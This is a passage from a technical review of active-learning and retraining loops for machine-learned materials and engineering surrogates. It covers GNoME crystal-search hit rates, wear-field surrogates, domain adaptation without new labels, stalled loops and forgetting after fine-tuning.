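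A single well-spread selection of structures can replace many rounds of retraining if the pool of candidates already contains the important cases. For titanium hydrides, one group in the review chose 954 diverse structures in a single step and obtained DFT results for 947 of them. The resulting potential had an error only about 1 meV per atom higher than that of one trained on 2,077 structures over 28 rounds of active learning. The pools for the lithium salt and the sulphur vacancy lacked important cases because the simulations that supplied the candidates depended on a faulty potential.

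### Hit rates in the GNoME search

The best-known example of retraining with a solver is GNoME, a 2023 search for stable crystals by Merchant and colleagues. Their networks predicted the energies of a very large number of candidates, DFT checked the most promising ones, and the results became training data for the next round. Among the checked candidates with a proposed crystal structure, the share that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80% over six rounds. Among those with only a proposed composition, for which the search tried 100 random structures each, it rose from under 3% to 33%.

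The hit rates were low at the start, as one would expect from a search that favours candidates whose energy the network underestimates. DFT calculations identify these false hits, and retraining on them corrects the errors that matter most to the search. Over the six rounds, the networks' average error only about halved, from 21 to 11 meV per atom, while the hit rate rose more than thirteenfold.

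The hit rate is a fair measure of usefulness because every round tested new candidates, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy far from the training data. The search made many candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, including ones from earlier rounds, so later candidates often closely resembled crystals in the training data. Li and colleagues similarly found that structures with five or more elements mostly lay inside the training domain.

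Later criticism has mainly concerned the value of the hits. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri argued in 2024 that there was little evidence of compounds in the list that were new, credible and useful. Stability in DFT also does not show that a laboratory can make a compound. A high hit rate therefore shows that the networks had learned to predict the solver's results well, but not that the compounds are useful or can be made.

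Loops that check predictions with laboratory tests avoid this problem but can check far fewer cases. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a search through 16,206 possible mixtures of nine elements for materials that turn heat into electricity. The researchers made and measured 80 of them and found three with a figure of merit above 2, which is very high for such materials. The model was a Gaussian process, not a neural network.

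### Filling in a fixed set of cases

Some loops improve a model within a domain that engineers fixed in advance. Kumar, Saikiran and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-guided active learning for surrogate prediction of stream-finishing wear fields*, studied a process that smooths a metal part by holding it in a rotating container of abrasive grains. How fast each area of the surface wears depends on the part's angle in the stream of grains. Simulating any one of the 696 orientations they considered takes hours, because the solver tracks 198,000 grains and their collisions.

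They first simulated 52 orientations, chosen by farthest-point sampling so that each of the 696 lay close to one of them. By their definition, every prediction was then interpolation. But the surrogate's average R² for the speed at which grains hit the surface head-on was 0.38 on 14 held-out orientations. The speeds changed too much between neighbouring orientations for a nearby training case to make the predictions reliable.

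In each of the next four rounds, Kumar and colleagues simulated the ten orientations on which an ensemble of 12 networks disagreed most. With 92 training simulations, the R² reached 0.86. The ensemble's disagreement was also a good guide to accuracy (rank correlation −0.77). Predictions could still be poor where disagreement was high, and for one such orientation the R² of the predicted wear was 0.11.

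The study does not compare this choice with a random one. Much of the improvement came in a single round, when the new orientations happened to lie near several of the held-out ones, and 40 random additions might have helped about as much. The loop also used only the original 696 orientations of one simple block. It avoided most of the simulations needed to cover a known set of cases, which is useful, but the study did not test whether the surrogate works for a part with a different shape.

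### Adaptation without new labels

Solver runs are expensive, so engineers would prefer to adapt a surrogate to a new range of designs without them. Setinek and colleagues tested methods that use only the inputs from the new range, such as the thickness of a metal slab, and none of the answers. Training minimises

error on old cases + λ × d(old representations, new representations),

where d measures how differently the network represents the two groups of cases, and λ sets the importance of this term. The idea is that if the network represents new cases in the same way as old ones, what it learned from the old cases should also apply to the new ones.

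The table gives the normalised error before and after adaptation, for the network with the lowest error in the new range on each task.

| Task | Trained range | New range |
|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.024 → 0.020 | 0.261 → 0.199 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.067 → 0.053 | 0.072 → 0.055 |
| Electric motor | 0.059 → 0.044 | 0.057 → 0.043 |
| Heatsink | 0.428 → 0.315 | 0.490 → 0.365 |

The error in the new range fell by about a quarter on every task. But except in hot rolling, it fell almost as much in the trained range, so the additional term seems to have improved the networks in general rather than closing the gap between the two ranges. In hot rolling, the error in the new range was still ten times the error in the trained range.

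Adaptation also made some results worse. In sheet metal forming, it lowered the average error over all quantities but raised the error in the stress along the sheet's centre line, which engineers use in practice, from 0.032 to 0.132. Engineers would not have noticed this without answers from the new range, and λ is difficult to choose for the same reason. A few solver runs in the new range would add information about how the metal behaves there, whereas making two groups of cases look alike does not.

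### Loops that stalled

A retraining loop can fail because it keeps proposing similar cases. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a search for chemical reactions of the small molecule methanimine, in which one loop still had energy errors of several eV after 47 rounds. On a map of the structures, the ones it had visited covered only about a hundredth of the area of its starting data. More labels of the same kind would not have helped much. Another loop with the same computing budget reached new structures by searching for new reaction products and the paths leading to them.

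A missing variable, like the air speed in the car example, can also stall a retraining loop. In a battery material made of sodium, iron and phosphate, iron atoms can carry either of two electric charges, and the arrangement of those charges affects the energy. Potentials that did not distinguish between the charges ranked the possible structures wrongly, and a search with one of them predicted four stable phases where experiments show three. A person had to recognise that the charge was missing before the potentials could be retrained with each iron atom's charge as an input. The retrained potentials correctly identified an experimentally confirmed phase as stable.

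### Forgetting, and gains beyond the new data

Retraining on a narrow set of new cases can make a model less accurate on other cases. In one study that Chepkasov and colleagues describe, researchers retrained a potential on gold surfaces. Its error on the bulk materials it was first trained on rose from 11 to 302 meV per atom. Its error in the surface energies of silver, copper, platinum and iridium rose from 27 to 88 meV per square ångström, although these metals are chemically similar to gold.

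The researchers then used both kinds of data to train a version with a shared network and separate outputs for the original data and for surfaces. The error on bulk materials rose only to 27 meV per atom. The error for the other four metals' surfaces fell to 16 meV per square ångström, below its value before any retraining. Training took about 100 times as long, and the error for gold itself was 2.8 meV per atom instead of 1.0.

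Selecting retraining cases at random can also contribute to forgetting. In a study of sodium-based solid electrolytes, retraining a pretrained potential on randomly chosen structures made it worse, while retraining it on a selection that covered the structures evenly improved it.

The improvement on the other four metals is one of the few results in which retraining made a model more accurate on materials that nobody had added to the training data. Pretrained potentials tend to predict too soft an energy surface for many materials. This shared error is a likely explanation for the improvement, because correcting it for gold can also correct it for silver. In tests on 1,000 compounds, adjusting a single number using one DFT calculation per compound reduced the force error by about 15% on average. There is no reason to expect retraining on one material to improve predictions for another if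 their errors have no common cause.

In a broader test, one group extended a potential from 5 to 25 chemical elements. In each round, their program searched for crystals on which three networks' energy predictions differed most, and the group labelled these with DFT. Reaching an error of 50 meV per atom took roughly 1,000 to 1,400 structures per element throughout, although later elements should have needed fewer if the potential had become steadily better at handling new ones. Training time fell sharply, and the potential learned sodium and silicon, which share a column of the periodic table with elements already in its training data, faster than oxygen and fluorine.
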